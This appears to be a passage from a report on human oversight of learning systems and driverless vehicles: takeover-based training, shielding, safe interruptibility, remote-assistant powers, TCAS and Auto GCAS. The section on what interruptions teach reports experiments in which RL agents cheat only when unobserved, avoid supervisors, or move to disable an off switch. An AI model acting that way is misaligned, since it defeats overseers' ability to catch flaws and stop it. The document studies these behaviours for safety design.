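The researchers tested the method on a real car weaving between simulated parked cars. Over the first 5,000 samples, the HG-DAgger policy had no collisions and never left the road. The DAgger policy had one collision and left the road once, and the policy trained by plain copying had one collision and left the road six times. The researchers warn that this is too little driving to be statistically meaningful. They also say the method is unsuitable where a person cannot recognise danger and react quickly.

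The researchers also used the takeovers to set a warning threshold. The learner consisted of several neural networks, and the researchers measured how much the networks' outputs differed whenever the person took over. The threshold was the average from the later takeovers. In simulation, the finished policy collided 12 times as often when it started in situations above the threshold as in situations below it. A developer could use such a threshold to decide when the vehicle should slow down or hand over control, although it would miss errors made when the networks' outputs were similar.

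In RL, the learner can combine takeovers with reward. Sygkounas, Athanasiadis and colleagues (2025), in *Interactive Double Deep Q-network*, introduced a method, iDDQN, based on Q-values. A *Q-value* is the learner's estimate of the total future reward that will follow from an action in a given situation. After each step, Q-learning compares the estimate with what happened and corrects it. During a takeover, iDDQN first blends its estimates for the person's action and its own:

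*Q*(combined) = *λ* × *Q*(human action) + (1 − *λ*) × *Q*(agent's action)

The weight *λ* sets how much the human action counts. The best version started with *λ* at 1 and reduced it to 0 over 80,000 steps, so the person shaped early learning and had no influence later. Sygkounas and colleagues trained the policies on simulated residential roads and then tested them on a coastal road that was not used in training. They compared their method with others, including DQfD, which learns first from recorded human driving and then by reinforcement learning.

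| Method | Average reward, residential roads | Average reward, unseen coastal road |
|---|---|---|
| iDDQN, *λ* falling from 1 to 0 | 859 | 235 |
| iDDQN, *λ* fixed at 1 | 812 | 157 |
| iDDQN, *λ* fixed at 0.5 | 695 | 82 |
| RL without human input | 762 | 78 |
| DQfD | 784 | 139 |
| HG-DAgger | 110 | 36 |

Human input helped, but on the residential roads an even blend of human and machine input did worse than no human input. Sygkounas and colleagues attribute this to conflict between the two. The coastal results were poor even for the best policy, which averaged 235 points. A drive ended either in a collision or at 1,000 points, which counted as success, so most of that policy's test drives ended in a crash.

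The experiment was also narrow. The car travelled at 32 to 40 km/h without brakes, so the policy only steered, and the researchers ran each version with human input only twice. People took over five times in all, on a schedule rather than when they saw danger. The experiment therefore tested how much a person helps the policy learn, and it provides little evidence about how well a person can prevent accidents.

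All these methods depend on the quality of the takeovers. In *Q-OIL* (2026), eight people supervised a simulated robot while it learned three tasks. They tended to step in when the robot stalled, and their action was better than the robot's in only 52% to 70% of corrections. One answer is to rely more on when people take over than on what they do. *UniIntervene++* (2026) describes an earlier method, RLIF, that treats the start of a takeover as a negative reward, so the person has to intervene at the right moments but does not have to steer well.

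### Trials on physical machines

Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *From Learning to Mastery*, trained an unmanned ground vehicle on Tianjin University's campus roads, among real pedestrians, cyclists and cars. The vehicle started with an untrained policy and no reward formula. When the human supervisor took over, the learning system gave the supervisor's action a value of +1 and its own overridden action a value of −1, then spread these values to similar situations. Training lasted 100,000 steps at ten steps a second, or a little under three hours, although the researchers describe it as about two hours.

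The supervisor took over constantly for the first 10,000 steps and less often from then until step 40,000. Takeovers rose again at around 50,000 steps, when the researchers introduced more complex traffic, and by 80,000 the vehicle could complete its route alone. It then drove a second route, where it passed a stationary vehicle and crossed a busy junction. The researchers describe its driving on both routes but give no failure rate.

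The simulator tests give a better idea of how many collisions the supervisor prevented. With a person ready to take over, the learner had about 32 collisions in 50,000 training steps, or 0.6 per thousand. The best of three RL methods without a supervisor had about 7.4 per thousand, and a person driving the whole time had about 0.5. Supervision made training nearly as safe as that person's own driving, but the supervisor had to do a lot of the driving, 14,800 of the 50,000 steps.

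Robot researchers are trying to reduce this workload by automating the takeovers. Deng, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *UniIntervene*, built a model that detects when a robot's exploration has stopped making progress and steers it back to a more promising position. On real manipulation tasks, it reduced human interventions by 57% and raised the average success rate by 8.6% compared with the best earlier methods. *UniIntervene++* extends this with a model that decides when to intervene, what to do and when to hand back control, but it keeps human takeover as an outer layer of safety. The 57% reduction shows that software can do much of the work of getting robots unstuck, but not that it can replace a person in stopping a robot that is about to hit someone.

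*Improving While Deployed* (Ren, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) used the largest set of takeovers, 11,162 by drivers and safety testers on roads in Chongqing, Beijing and Shanghai. Some people had stepped in too late and others without need, so a model that simply copied them could learn to react late or to abandon good manoeuvres. The researchers therefore generated alternatives for the seconds before each takeover, including the driver's correction made 0.5 to 2.5 seconds earlier. A separate model scored the alternatives, and the driving model learned from the best one if it clearly beat what had happened.

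The tests used 587 difficult scenes reconstructed from other logs. The original model got through 70.9% of them, a model that copied the drivers directly 75.3%, and the new method 81.6%. Copying the drivers made the car slightly worse when other vehicles cut in front of it. Even the new method failed in about half of the scenes where the car had to pass an obstacle with oncoming traffic. The surrounding traffic only replayed its recorded movements, so the tests do not show how other drivers would respond to the improved car.

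### Blocking by rule

A developer who can state the danger precisely may not need a person to watch for it. In *shielding*, a formal rule blocks unsafe actions instead. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017), Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues compute the shield before training from a safety requirement written in logic and a simplified model of how the surroundings can behave. The shield can act before the learner chooses, by offering it only safe actions, or afterwards, by replacing any unsafe choice. Either way, it intervenes only when safety is at stake, and it can stay in place after training.

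The shield must also block actions that would make a later accident unavoidable. Suppose a car approaches a barrier at 15 metres per second and can brake at 5 metres per second squared. It needs 15² ÷ (2 × 5) = 22.5 metres to stop, so the shield prevents the car from keeping its speed if another step at that speed would leave it less than 22.5 metres from the barrier. Alshiekh and colleagues calculate which actions to block by treating the problem as a game between the system and its surroundings. The shield never allows a state from which the surroundings could force an accident.

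The same example shows how a shield can fail when its logic is correct but its model is wrong. On a wet road, the car might brake at only 2.5 metres per second squared and need 45 metres to stop. A shield computed for a dry road would still let the car keep its speed 30 metres from the obstacle, where a collision is already certain. A person would probably notice the rain, although few people could judge the stopping distance to within a few metres.

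| | Person | Learned Blocker | Shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it needs | Someone who recognises danger in time | Examples of blocked and permitted actions | A written rule and a model of the surroundings |
| Main cost | Hours of watching, which grow as errors become rarer | Labelling, correction and retraining | Specialist work and computation before training |
| Likely blind spot | Very fast events and lapses of attention | Situations unlike its examples | Dangers missing from the rule or the model |

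Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, note that shields usually assume the behavior of the safety-relevant surroundings is known, which it seldom is in practice. Their shield uses ranges of possible probabilities for that behavior and assumes the worst case within them. They prove that it permits every policy that is safe in that worst case, and no others. A developer can estimate the ranges from observations, but the guarantee then holds only with a certain probability. The guarantee also covers only the dangers the developer thought to include.

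A shield can enforce speed limits, distances and boundaries at every step without tiring, while a person can watch for problems its rules don't cover. Using both means the person has to block fewer actions, which saves effort, but the cases left to them are rarer and stranger.

### What interruptions teach the learner

Blocking an action changes what a learning system experiences, and the system may learn from that change. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a robot that can either sort boxes in a warehouse or carry boxes in from outside. Carrying boxes in is more important, so the robot gets a larger reward for it. But it rains half the time, and when the robot is out in the rain, a person shuts it down and carries it indoors. These interruptions may teach the robot to prefer staying inside, although nobody intended this.

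Their definition of *safe interruptibility* rules this out. A learner is safely interruptible if, in the long run, it settles on the behaviour that would be best if nobody ever interrupted it again. Whether this happens depends on how the learner updates its Q-values. Two standard methods, Q-learning and Sarsa, differ in one term:

- Q-learning: reward now + *γ* × the value of the *best* action in the next state
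- Sarsa: reward now + *γ* × the value of the action *actually taken* in the next state

Here *γ* is the discount, which makes later rewards count for less. This example uses Orseau and Armstrong's numbers in an invented setting. A delivery robot starts at a depot. It can take the main road, which earns 0.9 and leads back to the depot, or enter an alley, which earns 1. From the alley it can drive on to the depot and earn another 1, but half the time a supervisor makes it wait in the alley, so it earns 0 for that step before returning. The discount is 0.5.

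Q-learning calculates the alley's value from the best action available there, which is to drive on. Alternating between the depot and the alley then earns 1 at every step, for a discounted total of 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 2. Taking the main road once and acting optimally afterward gives 0.9 + (0.5 × 2) = 1.9, so Q-learning selects the alley.

Sarsa's value estimates include the forced waits. Staying on the main road is worth 0.9 + 0.45 + 0.225 + … = 1.8. The next step in the alley earns 0.5 on average, and the robot then returns to a depot worth 1.8, so being in the alley is worth 0.5 + (0.5 × 1.8) = 1.4. Entering the alley is therefore worth 1 + (0.5 × 1.4) = 1.7.

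| Learned value at the depot | Enter the alley | Take the main road | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 2.0 | 1.9 | Alley |
| Sarsa | 1.7 | 1.8 | Main road |

With these rewards, Sarsa starts avoiding the alley once the supervisor interrupts more than 30% of the time. Orseau and Armstrong show that a small change makes Sarsa safely interruptible. When the supervisor interrupts, the update uses the action the policy would have chosen instead of the one the supervisor imposed.

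Which lesson is better depends on why the supervisor stops the robot. If the alley is closed only during testing, Q-learning teaches the robot the right lesson. But suppose the supervisor stops the robot whenever children are in the alley, and the robot's sensors don't detect them. Driving on then earns its full reward every time the robot does it, because the supervisor has prevented all the bad cases. Q-learning therefore assigns a high value to using the alley, and the robot will keep using it after the supervisor has gone.

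Saunders and colleagues' method penalizes the learner when a person blocks its action, which discourages it from proposing that action again. However, the learner can avoid the penalty either by giving up the dangerous action or by avoiding the supervisor.

In *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, Langlois and Everitt (2021) examined when a learner will avoid its supervisor. They proved that Q-learning and a corrected form of Sarsa ignore any changes others make to their actions. Ordinary Sarsa takes future interventions into account and may steer towards places where they are less likely. Methods that search for the policy with the most reward, such as evolution strategies, can also adapt to interventions.

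In one of their experiments, a learner could do a task in a simulation or for real, and could do it honestly or cheat by exploiting a flaw that earned an extra point. If it chose the real task, the supervisor first ran its policy in the simulation and aborted the real task if the policy cheated there. Each method behaved the same way in all 100 of its runs. Q-learning chose the real task and cheated in the simulation, where the supervisor caught it. Ordinary Sarsa stayed in the simulation, where nobody checked it, and cheated. The evolution strategy behaved honestly in the simulation and then cheated in the real task.

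Q-learning earned less reward than the evolution strategy, but Langlois and Everitt consider it preferable because its failure shows the supervisor that the reward is flawed. In another of their experiments, a grid world where a supervisor could halt the learner, Q-learning left the off switch alone, while ordinary Sarsa and the evolution strategy moved to disable it. Q-learning did worse in a second grid world, where the learner could drink whisky for a small reward, after which many of its moves became random. Q-learning drank the whisky and the other two avoided it. A learner that disregards interference by its supervisor also disregards damage to its own controls, unless the developer records the two differently.

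The proofs assume that the learner can list all its states and tries every action in every state infinitely often. A car with cameras and a neural network meets neither condition. Orseau and Armstrong also leave open whether methods that adjust a policy directly can easily be made safely interruptible. A developer who uses such a method should test whether the policy behaves differently when the supervisor is absent, because the theory does not rule this out.

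### After deployment

If the blocking stops when the product goes into service, the policy may still attempt the actions that were blocked during training. In Saunders and colleagues' Pong experiment, a learner that had mastered the game still tried a catastrophic action about once in 80 episodes. Switching off learning reduced this to about once in 330, and the attempts stopped when the policy also always took its top-ranked action. In Pong, a frozen policy without randomness was safe without blocking, but a policy that keeps learning in service needs its Blocker permanently.

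A short period without takeovers is weak evidence that a system is reliable. The Tianjin vehicle could complete its route alone after 80,000 steps, and the remaining 20,000 steps amount to 33 minutes. Even if the supervisor never intervened in that time, the vehicle might still need a takeover as often as every 11 minutes on average, at 95% confidence. A good record in one place also does not necessarily carry over to another, as the iDDQN policy's collisions on the coastal road show.

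Takeover logs contain only the errors that people noticed. A mistake that every supervisor missed is recorded as normal driving, and the policy learns to repeat it. More supervision of the same kind will not fix this, but developers can look for such mistakes in crash reports, in simulation or by having someone else review the recordings. Once a company removes the driver, it also loses the takeovers that Ren and colleagues used to improve their model, and nobody on board can correct the vehicle.

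## Choosing what the person may decide

A company that removes the driver has to decide what a person at a distance may still do. The four main options are to *approve* an action before it happens, *override* an action the machine would otherwise carry out, *advise* the machine, and *take over* the controls.

Suppose a lorry is blocking one side of a narrow street, and a driverless car can pass only by crossing the centre line. If a person must approve the car's plan, the car waits until they do. A person with an override watches the car pull out and can stop it. An adviser tells the car that the lorry's driver has walked away, and the software works out what to do. A person who takes over steers the car around the lorry.

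| Power | What it demands of the person | If the person is wrong | If the person is absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve | Understanding the plan before the scene changes | A bad plan goes ahead, or a good one has to wait | The machine waits |
| Override | Constant attention and quick recognition of errors | The person stops a correct action or makes it worse | The machine's errors go ahead |
| Advise | Knowledge that the machine lacks | The machine may act on false information | The machine acts without the advice or stays where it is |
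| Take over | Driving skill, a good view and a steady connection | The vehicle does the wrong thing, unless built-in limits prevent it | Nobody drives, so the vehicle must already be safe |

A whole fleet can stop if too few people are available to help. Koopman, who has worked on self-driving car safety for about 30 years, warns in *All Robotaxis Have Remote Drivers* (2025) that a power cut or an earthquake could leave hundreds of robotaxis waiting for help at once and blocking emergency crews.

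A designer can also grant the power to prevent an action without the power to make it happen, or the reverse. If the car must wait for a person's approval and also pass its own safety check before moving, the person and the software can each prevent the manoeuvre, but neither can force it. Suppose that, of all dangerous plans, the person wrongly approves 5% and the software's check misses 10%. If these errors are independent, only 0.5% of dangerous plans go ahead, but if the person and the software rely on the same dazzled camera, the figure could be close to 5%. A double check also makes the car get stuck more often, because either check can hold it up.

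### What seven companies told the US Senate

On 3 February 2026, Senator Edward Markey asked seven American companies what their remote staff were allowed to do, and all of them had replied by the end of March. Aurora, which runs driverless trucks, gave its staff the least direct power over the vehicle, and Tesla gave its staff the most. Interiano (2026) writes in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* that Aurora's remote staff provide information or advice and "cannot remotely drive an Aurora vehicle".

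| Company | What remote staff may do | What the vehicle's software may do |
|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Give information or advice when the truck requests it | Follow the advice only if it finds a safe way to do so |
| Nuro | Give limited, structured input | Override input that could create a risk |
| Waymo | Answer requests, and in complex cases propose a path | Use or reject the answer |
| Zoox | Assess the scene or suggest a path | Decide whether and how to follow the guidance |
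| May Mobility | Suggest driving choices, or approve the vehicle's proposals to go outside its pre-approved behaviour | Reject, adjust or delay the choice |
| Motional | Approve the vehicle's plan or suggest another | Refuse to proceed if it detects a risk |
| Tesla | Advise, change the path, nudge the car a short distance and, as a last resort, drive it | Grant or withhold direct control |

Waymo's *Fleet response* describes a typical exchange, in which a car reaches a construction site with cones in an unusual pattern and sends staff a question about which lane is closed. Staff can mark a lane as closed, ask the car to use a particular lane, or draw a suggested path. Waymo's letter describes a car that delayed taking a suggested path because a cyclist was about to enter it. The car also doesn't have to wait for an answer, and Waymo reports that its software resolves the vast majority of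 requests before anyone replies.

Motional's arrangement is closer to approval. A car that encounters unusual traffic controls at a pickup point stops and sends its plan to an agent, who can accept it or suggest something else, such as two lane changes to get around a blockage. If they can't resolve the problem remotely, the car stays where it is and the company may send someone. Motional's letter shows how the person's job can change as the software improves. In 2022, about 90% of remote interactions concerned unusual stationary obstacles, compared with about 6% now. These percentages don't show whether the total number of interactions fell.

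Tesla's staff may take direct control only after exhausting every other option. They can begin only when the car is moving at 2 mph or less, and the software then caps the speed at 10 mph. Elsewhere in its letter, Tesla says the car must be stationary. The software also checks the connection and the vehicle's condition before it accepts commands. The cap limits the damage a remote driver can do, since a car at 10 mph has a ninth of the energy it has at 30 mph. But at 10 mph the car still travels about four and a half metres every second, fast enough to hit someone the cameras don't show.

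Waymo says it does not use remote driving, but it has built a tool for moving a stopped car from a fast road onto the shoulder. A specially trained agent can prompt the car to move forward at 2 mph, with the steering held at fixed angles. As of February 2026, nobody had used the tool outside training.

Some companies rely more on remote drivers. The newsletter Changing Lanes reports that remote operators at the Chinese companies Baidu Apollo Go and WeRide can drive the vehicles.

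### When the machine has the final say

In most of the American designs, the software makes the final decision on a manoeuvre. Staff at Aurora, Nuro, Waymo and Zoox cannot force a vehicle to follow their advice. Waymo's staff cannot always prevent a manoeuvre either, because the car may proceed without them. At May Mobility and Motional, a person can hold up a plan by withholding approval, but the software can still reject a plan that the person has approved. Even Tesla's remote drivers cannot drive until the software grants them access.

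The companies give several reasons for this. The vehicle has the most recent view of the road, while a remote worker sees it after a delay. Zoox writes that its robotaxi would not act on guidance that conflicts with reality, even if the worker's picture was out of date. Waymo points out that avoiding a collision cannot wait for an answer from an operations centre. Connections also fail, so a vehicle has to be able to reach a safe state by itself. If nobody answers an Aurora truck, it is supposed to make a safe manoeuvre such as pulling off the freeway. Aurora also argues that if its own staff cannot steer the truck remotely, an intruder cannot either.

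Tesla allows direct control so that a remote driver can move a badly placed car without waiting for a first responder or a Tesla employee to reach it.

Outsiders have little data to test the companies' accounts of their own designs. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from Senator Edward J. Markey's office, reports that all seven companies refused to disclose how often their staff intervene. It also reports that every company claimed its software would ignore dangerous advice. The report casts doubt on this claim because federal investigators found that a Waymo car had illegally passed a school bus after a remote worker gave it wrong information.

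### Koopman's objection to "advice"

Koopman argues that much of what the industry calls advice is really driving. In *Laundering Accountability with Embodied AI*, Koopman asks the reader to imagine a trolley that steers itself along a fixed route, so that the only driving decision is whether to stop or go at traffic lights. A person on board works the pedals and is plainly the driver. He then changes the arrangement one step at a time:

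1. The person moves to a remote centre and watches the road on video.
2. Two buttons, "stop" and "go", replace the pedals.
3. Software makes the routine decisions, but the person supervises and corrects them.
4. The software becomes reliable enough to run alone, and connects to a person only when it is uncertain about the colour of a light.
5. The person's answer becomes one input among many to a machine-learning system, which has learned to move the trolley when the answer is "go".
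6. The company changes the person's job title from "operator" to "assistant".

The last change does not affect how the trolley works. If the person presses "go" at a red light, the trolley enters the junction, just as it did when the person had pedals. Koopman concludes that anyone whose advice is very likely to change a vehicle's behaviour in a way that affects safety is in effect a remote driver, and should owe other road users a duty of care.

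In a similar case in San Francisco in January 2024, a remote worker wrongly indicated that a light was green, and a Waymo car drove through the red light. A moped rider with a green light lost control and fell, apparently in reaction to the car, though no injuries were reported. The software was allowed to reject the worker's answer, but the worker's mistake determined what the car did.

Koopman's *Remote Assistants for Autonomous Vehicles* lists other questions that a remote assistant might have to settle, including what a traffic officer's gesture means, whether a shape is a person or a trick of the light, and whether a car may move after a crash that might have involved a pedestrian.

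Whether Koopman is right about a particular design depends on how well the software can check the worker's answer. When a worker proposes a path, the car can compare it with what its sensors detect and stop for a cyclist. When the car requests the colour of a light because its own reading is uncertain, it has much less to check the answer against, although it may still detect crossing traffic. Suppose, for illustration, that staff answer one request in 200 wrongly, and that the software rejects 90% of wrong answers about paths but only 10% of wrong answers about lights. One path request in 2,000 would then lead to a wrong action, compared with about one light request in 220. A regulator could obtain real rejection rates by having a company feed wrong answers to its software in simulation and count how many it rejects. Waymo writes that it tests whether its system performs as designed with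 every software release, but its letter gives no rejection rate.

Koopman would prefer that either the computer or a qualified human driver be fully in charge at any moment. If the computer accepts bad advice, the fault lies with the computer and its manufacturer. If it cannot handle a situation, it should hand over full control. This would remove the doubt about who is driving, but even a person who only had to identify the colour of a light would need the view, controls and connection to drive the car. Koopman accepts that remote driving will often be infeasible, and says that where it is, vehicles would need a safety driver on board.

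A machine that decides when to request help can also fail to wait for it. In San Francisco, a Cruise robotaxi struck a pedestrian and trapped her underneath. The car alerted its operations centre but misclassified the type of crash. Without waiting for a reply, it began to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. The decision to move was well suited to human approval, because the car could have stayed still while someone looked and listened, and moving could cause irreversible harm. As Koopman points out, approval would have helped only if the person giving it had noticed the pedestrian.

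Waymo's cars are designed to pull over after a collision, with or without human confirmation. That may be right on a fast road, where a stopped car endangers others, but safety then depends on how well the software detects a trapped person.

### A controller against a collision-avoidance system

Changing Lanes defends Waymo's design by comparing its remote staff to air traffic controllers, who guide aircraft without steering them. But a controller's instruction can determine what an aircraft does. On 1 July 2002, one such instruction contributed to a collision over Überlingen, in southern Germany, that killed all 71 people aboard the two aircraft.

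*Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200*, an account by the US aviation regulator, the FAA, describes a Bashkirian Airlines Tupolev carrying 69 people and a DHL cargo Boeing with two pilots on crossing paths at 36,000 feet. One controller in Zurich was handling the whole airspace from two screens ten feet apart. Maintenance work had disabled the main telephone line and the visual collision warning on his radar.

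Both aircraft carried TCAS, a collision-avoidance system that works independently of controllers. Each unit exchanges radio signals with nearby aircraft and calculates the time until their closest approach. At this height it warns the crew when less than 48 seconds remain, and at 35 seconds it issues a *resolution advisory*, an instruction to climb or descend. The two units coordinate so that one aircraft climbs while the other descends.

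The controller noticed the conflict late and told the Tupolev to descend. Seven seconds later, TCAS instructed the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend. The Tupolev's co-pilot pointed out the instruction to climb, but the commander replied that the controller was guiding them down, and the crew kept descending. The Boeing's crew obeyed TCAS and descended too.

The controller didn't know about either advisory. He repeated his instruction and told the Tupolev's crew that the other aircraft was ahead to their right, when it was approaching from the left. By the time the Boeing's crew reported their descent, he was busy at the other screen. The aircraft collided 36 seconds after the first advisory.

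The German investigators, the BFU, found that the two immediate causes were the controller's late instruction and the Tupolev crew's decision to keep following it against TCAS. According to the BFU report, as quoted in MiGFlug's *Überlingen*, the collision would not have happened if both crews had obeyed TCAS.

The Tupolev's crew had been trained to put the controller first, though. Their operations manual treated the controller's instructions as the most important safeguard and TCAS as an additional one. The TCAS manufacturer's guide called it a "backup" to air traffic control, which could suggest the same priority. The Boeing's operator trained its crews to follow TCAS, so each crew did what it had learned, with fatal results. The BFU listed the incomplete and contradictory rules among the underlying causes, along with the practice of leaving one controller on duty while the other rested.

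The same conflict of authority had nearly caused a collision in Japan the year before. A controller confused two flight numbers and told a climbing Boeing 747 to descend. Its TCAS then issued an advisory to climb, but the crew kept descending towards a DC-10 that was descending on its own TCAS advisory. The pilots could see each other, and the 747's crew avoided a collision by diving under the DC-10, a sudden manoeuvre that seriously injured nine people. Human judgment helped to prevent the collision after contributing to the danger, but it depended on good visibility to do so.

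In November 2003, the International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN agency for aviation, ruled that a resolution advisory takes precedence over a controller's instruction. FlightGlobal quotes the BFU's reasoning that the only procedure under TCAS after an advisory is to follow it, even if the crew must depart from other rules.

The pilots still move the controls, but they should not weigh the advisory against other opinions. TCAS measures the other aircraft's distance and height directly, and the crew has about half a minute. Each advisory is also half of a joint plan for the two aircraft, so a crew that chooses its own direction can make things worse, even if its choice would have been reasonable had the other aircraft stayed level.

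### Taking control from a pilot who cannot respond

Unlike TCAS, Auto GCAS, a system that prevents fighter aircraft from hitting the ground, does not need a pilot to carry out its instructions. The US Air Force introduced it on some F-16s in 2014. According to the US Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL), 75% of F-16 pilot deaths occurred when pilots flew undamaged aircraft into the ground. The pilots had lost consciousness in hard turns, lost track of which way was up, or concentrated too closely on a target or another task.

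Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* describes a system that combines an aircraft's position and performance with a digital map of the terrain to predict whether the aircraft is about to hit the ground. At the last moment, the system rolls the wings level and pulls up at five times the force of gravity. In one training flight, a student pilot passed out during a high-speed manoeuvre. The system began the recovery, and the student regained consciousness partway through and pulled up harder.

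A system that required the pilot's approval would have failed in this case. A conscious pilot can still cancel the recovery, but it goes ahead if the pilot does nothing. That is the right default when a pilot who does nothing most likely hasn't noticed the danger or cannot act. The system also waits until the last moment, so it doesn't interrupt low flying that the pilot has under control.

By April 2022, the Air Force Safety Center had credited automatic ground-collision avoidance with saving 12 F-16s and three F-22s, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Air Force Credits AGCAS For Saving F-22s And Their Pilots* (2022). Lockheed Martin counts 13 pilots saved in the 12 F-16s. The total depends partly on judgments about what the pilots would otherwise have done. The Mobility Forum's *Software Saves Lives* (2022) reports that Lockheed Martin considered only one of the three F-22 incidents a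 definite save.

AFRL's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* states that the system can prevent 98% of such F-16 deaths. The published saves support the case for automatic control, but they show only its benefits. A full assessment would also need the number of needless pull-ups and any harm they caused. Pilots might also take more risks because they have the system. The director of the F-35 test force told AFRL that pilots "cannot use Auto GCAS as a crutch" and should fly as if they did not have it.

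Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS* reports that the US Navy will also fit the system to its Super Hornet and Growler jets to reduce crashes into terrain.

TCAS and Auto GCAS are good candidates for the final say because each only has to predict a collision from measurable quantities and call for one of a few simple manoeuvres. Their record does much less to support letting a robotaxi overrule a person about what a police officer's gesture means.

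### Matching the power to the conditions

A designer can start with the time available, because a person who cannot respond in time cannot use any of the four powers. If there is enough time, the designer can then consider whether the person or the system has better information, whether a mistake can be undone, and how good the connection is. These conditions can change during a single journey. A car might need to brake for a child without human approval, but wait for approval before moving again.

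A car may stop at a junction because its software cannot identify the colour of the light. It can wait, although it may hold up traffic. A remote worker may recognise the signal more reliably, but entering on red could kill someone. Requiring approval suits this case better than offering advice that the car may use or ignore. The car should wait for the worker's approval, and even then it should not move if it detects crossing traffic. The approval should expire quickly, because the light can change before the answer arrives. May Mobility's software already rejects expired commands.

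If a person and a machine can both give instructions, the designer must also decide in advance which one takes priority, and train everyone to follow that rule. The bottom row of the table covers decisions made too quickly for a person to use any of the four powers, so people have to set the limits beforehand.

| Power | Time available | Who has the better information | Can people undo a mistake? | Connection |
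|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve | The machine can wait safely for an answer | The person can judge the plan well, preferably from a separate source | Often not, but they can make up for a delay | Can tolerate short delays if approvals expire |
| Override | The person can notice an error and act before it does harm | The person can recognise errors that the machine misses | Stopping the action is safe or easy to reverse | Fast and continuous, or the person is on board |
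| Advise | The machine stays safe while it waits, or can go on without an answer | The person knows something the machine does not, and the machine can check the advice | The machine can abandon the action if conditions change | Can tolerate interruptions |
| Take over | The vehicle is stopped or very slow, so the person can study the scene | The person has a full view and the machine cannot cope | Low speed limits the damage | Continuous, and tested before the handover |
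| None at that moment | Too little for a person to respond | The machine measures the danger directly | No, and waiting would also cause serious harm | None needed |

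## Checking that the person has time to act

A correct answer from a remote worker does no good if it arrives after the crash. A designer can check for this by adding up every delay between the vehicle and the person and comparing the total with the time left before harm:

**detection + transmission to the person + understanding + decision + transmission back + vehicle response < time to harm**

Detection is the time the vehicle takes to detect that it needs help. The two transmission times are the latency in each direction, and the vehicle's response includes the seconds it spends braking or steering. If the total exceeds the time to harm, the person isn't the final decision-maker, even if the company's procedures assign them that role.

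A car at 35 mph covers about 15.6 metres a second. Suppose the network latency is 250 milliseconds each way, and the person needs five seconds to understand the scene and choose. The car then travels about 86 metres in the 5.5 seconds between sending its request and the advice taking effect. The person's five seconds account for 78 of those metres and the network for 8. Halving the latency would shorten that distance by about 4 metres, while a clearer display that helped the person decide two seconds sooner would shorten it by 31.

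If the advice is to stop, the car needs more room. The figures in the table are based on half a second for detection, a constant speed until the advice arrives, and then braking at 5 metres per second squared.

| Speed | Distance to stop if the car brakes by itself | Distance to stop if it waits for a person |
|---|---|---|
| 10 mph | 4 m | 29 m |
| 20 mph | 12 m | 62 m |
| 35 mph | 32 m | 118 m |
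| 50 mph | 61 m | 184 m |

If a pedestrian steps out 20 metres ahead of a car at 35 mph, the car will reach them in 1.3 seconds, which is too soon for anyone in an operations centre to help. If a lane is closed 200 metres ahead, the car doesn't have to start braking until 24 metres before the cones, so there are about 11 seconds to get an answer from the centre. An answer after six seconds arrives in time, and a late answer does no harm as long as the car starts braking by itself at the 24-metre mark.

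A decision can wait for a person if the vehicle has a safe fallback and can still begin it when the time for an answer runs out. Choosing a route, passing a parked lorry and interpreting an unclear signal while stopped can usually wait, but emergency braking, swerving and reacting to a car that cuts in cannot.

### How long drivers take to resume control

Most of the evidence on human response times comes from experiments in which a car drives itself and then hands control to the driver. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined the results of 129 such studies, which had 4,556 participants in total. It defined takeover time as the interval between the request, or the appearance of the hazard, and the driver's first braking, steering or button press. The average was 2.72 seconds, but averages for individual experimental conditions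 ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Only five of the studies used a real car.

Much of this variation depends on what the driver was doing and how the car alerted them. The second and fourth rows of the table are each based on five or fewer studies.

| Condition | Effect on average takeover time |
|---|---|
| Using a handheld device | 1.33 seconds slower |
| Eyes closed beforehand | 1.19 seconds slower |
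| Second takeover instead of the first | 1.00 second faster |
| Alert by sound instead of by sight alone | 1.41 seconds faster |

Drivers also responded faster in more urgent situations, averaging 2.25 seconds when urgency was high and 3.95 seconds when it was low. The longest average, almost 20 seconds, came from an experiment that gave drivers a 60-second countdown. A slow takeover may therefore mean only that the driver saw no reason to hurry.

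Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles*, removed the time pressure. Their 26 drivers either monitored the automation or read a newspaper until the car prompted them to take over. According to Eureka Magazine's *takeover time in driverless cars crucial to safety*, the simulated car was travelling at 70 mph and the drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to take control. The car would have covered about 60 metres in the fastest driver's time and about 800 in the slowest's. Drivers who were reading took longer, and their times varied more. The experiment is a good guide to planned handovers, such as one before a motorway exit, but it cannot show how quickly the slowest driver would have reacted in an emergency.

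The University of Southampton's *'Takeover time' in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017) concludes that designers should consider the whole range of takeover times, not just the average. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, reviewed 100 articles and found that takeover times typically have a long tail, with some drivers needing far longer than the average. Martens and Zhang (2020), in *Transition from automated to manual driving*, write that the drivers who crash are in that tail.

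The same reasoning applies to remote staff. Suppose a team takes five seconds on average to answer, but more than 12 seconds for one request in 20. At 35 mph, including latency, the car travels 86 metres before a five-second answer takes effect and 196 metres before a 12-second one does. The designer has to decide what share of requests may go unanswered in time, allow enough distance for staff to answer the others, and make sure that the car can cope alone when an answer doesn't arrive in time.

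However, results from drivers do not transfer directly to remote staff. A driver may have been glancing at the road, while a remote worker has not seen the scene before joining. But the vehicle has often stopped by then. Waymo's letter to Senator Markey gives the average time from request to delivered advice as "a matter of seconds", including latency, but omits the range.

### Touching the controls and understanding the scene

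A driver can have both hands on the wheel before they know what is happening. Liang and colleagues distinguish *motor readiness*, when the driver first touches the controls, from the first deliberate control of the car, which researchers usually measure by a minimum turn of the wheel or by brake pedal pressure above 10%. Studies in the review found that the time to motor readiness hardly changed between situations, perhaps because reaching for the wheel is close to a reflex. Touching the wheel quickly is therefore weak evidence that the driver is ready.

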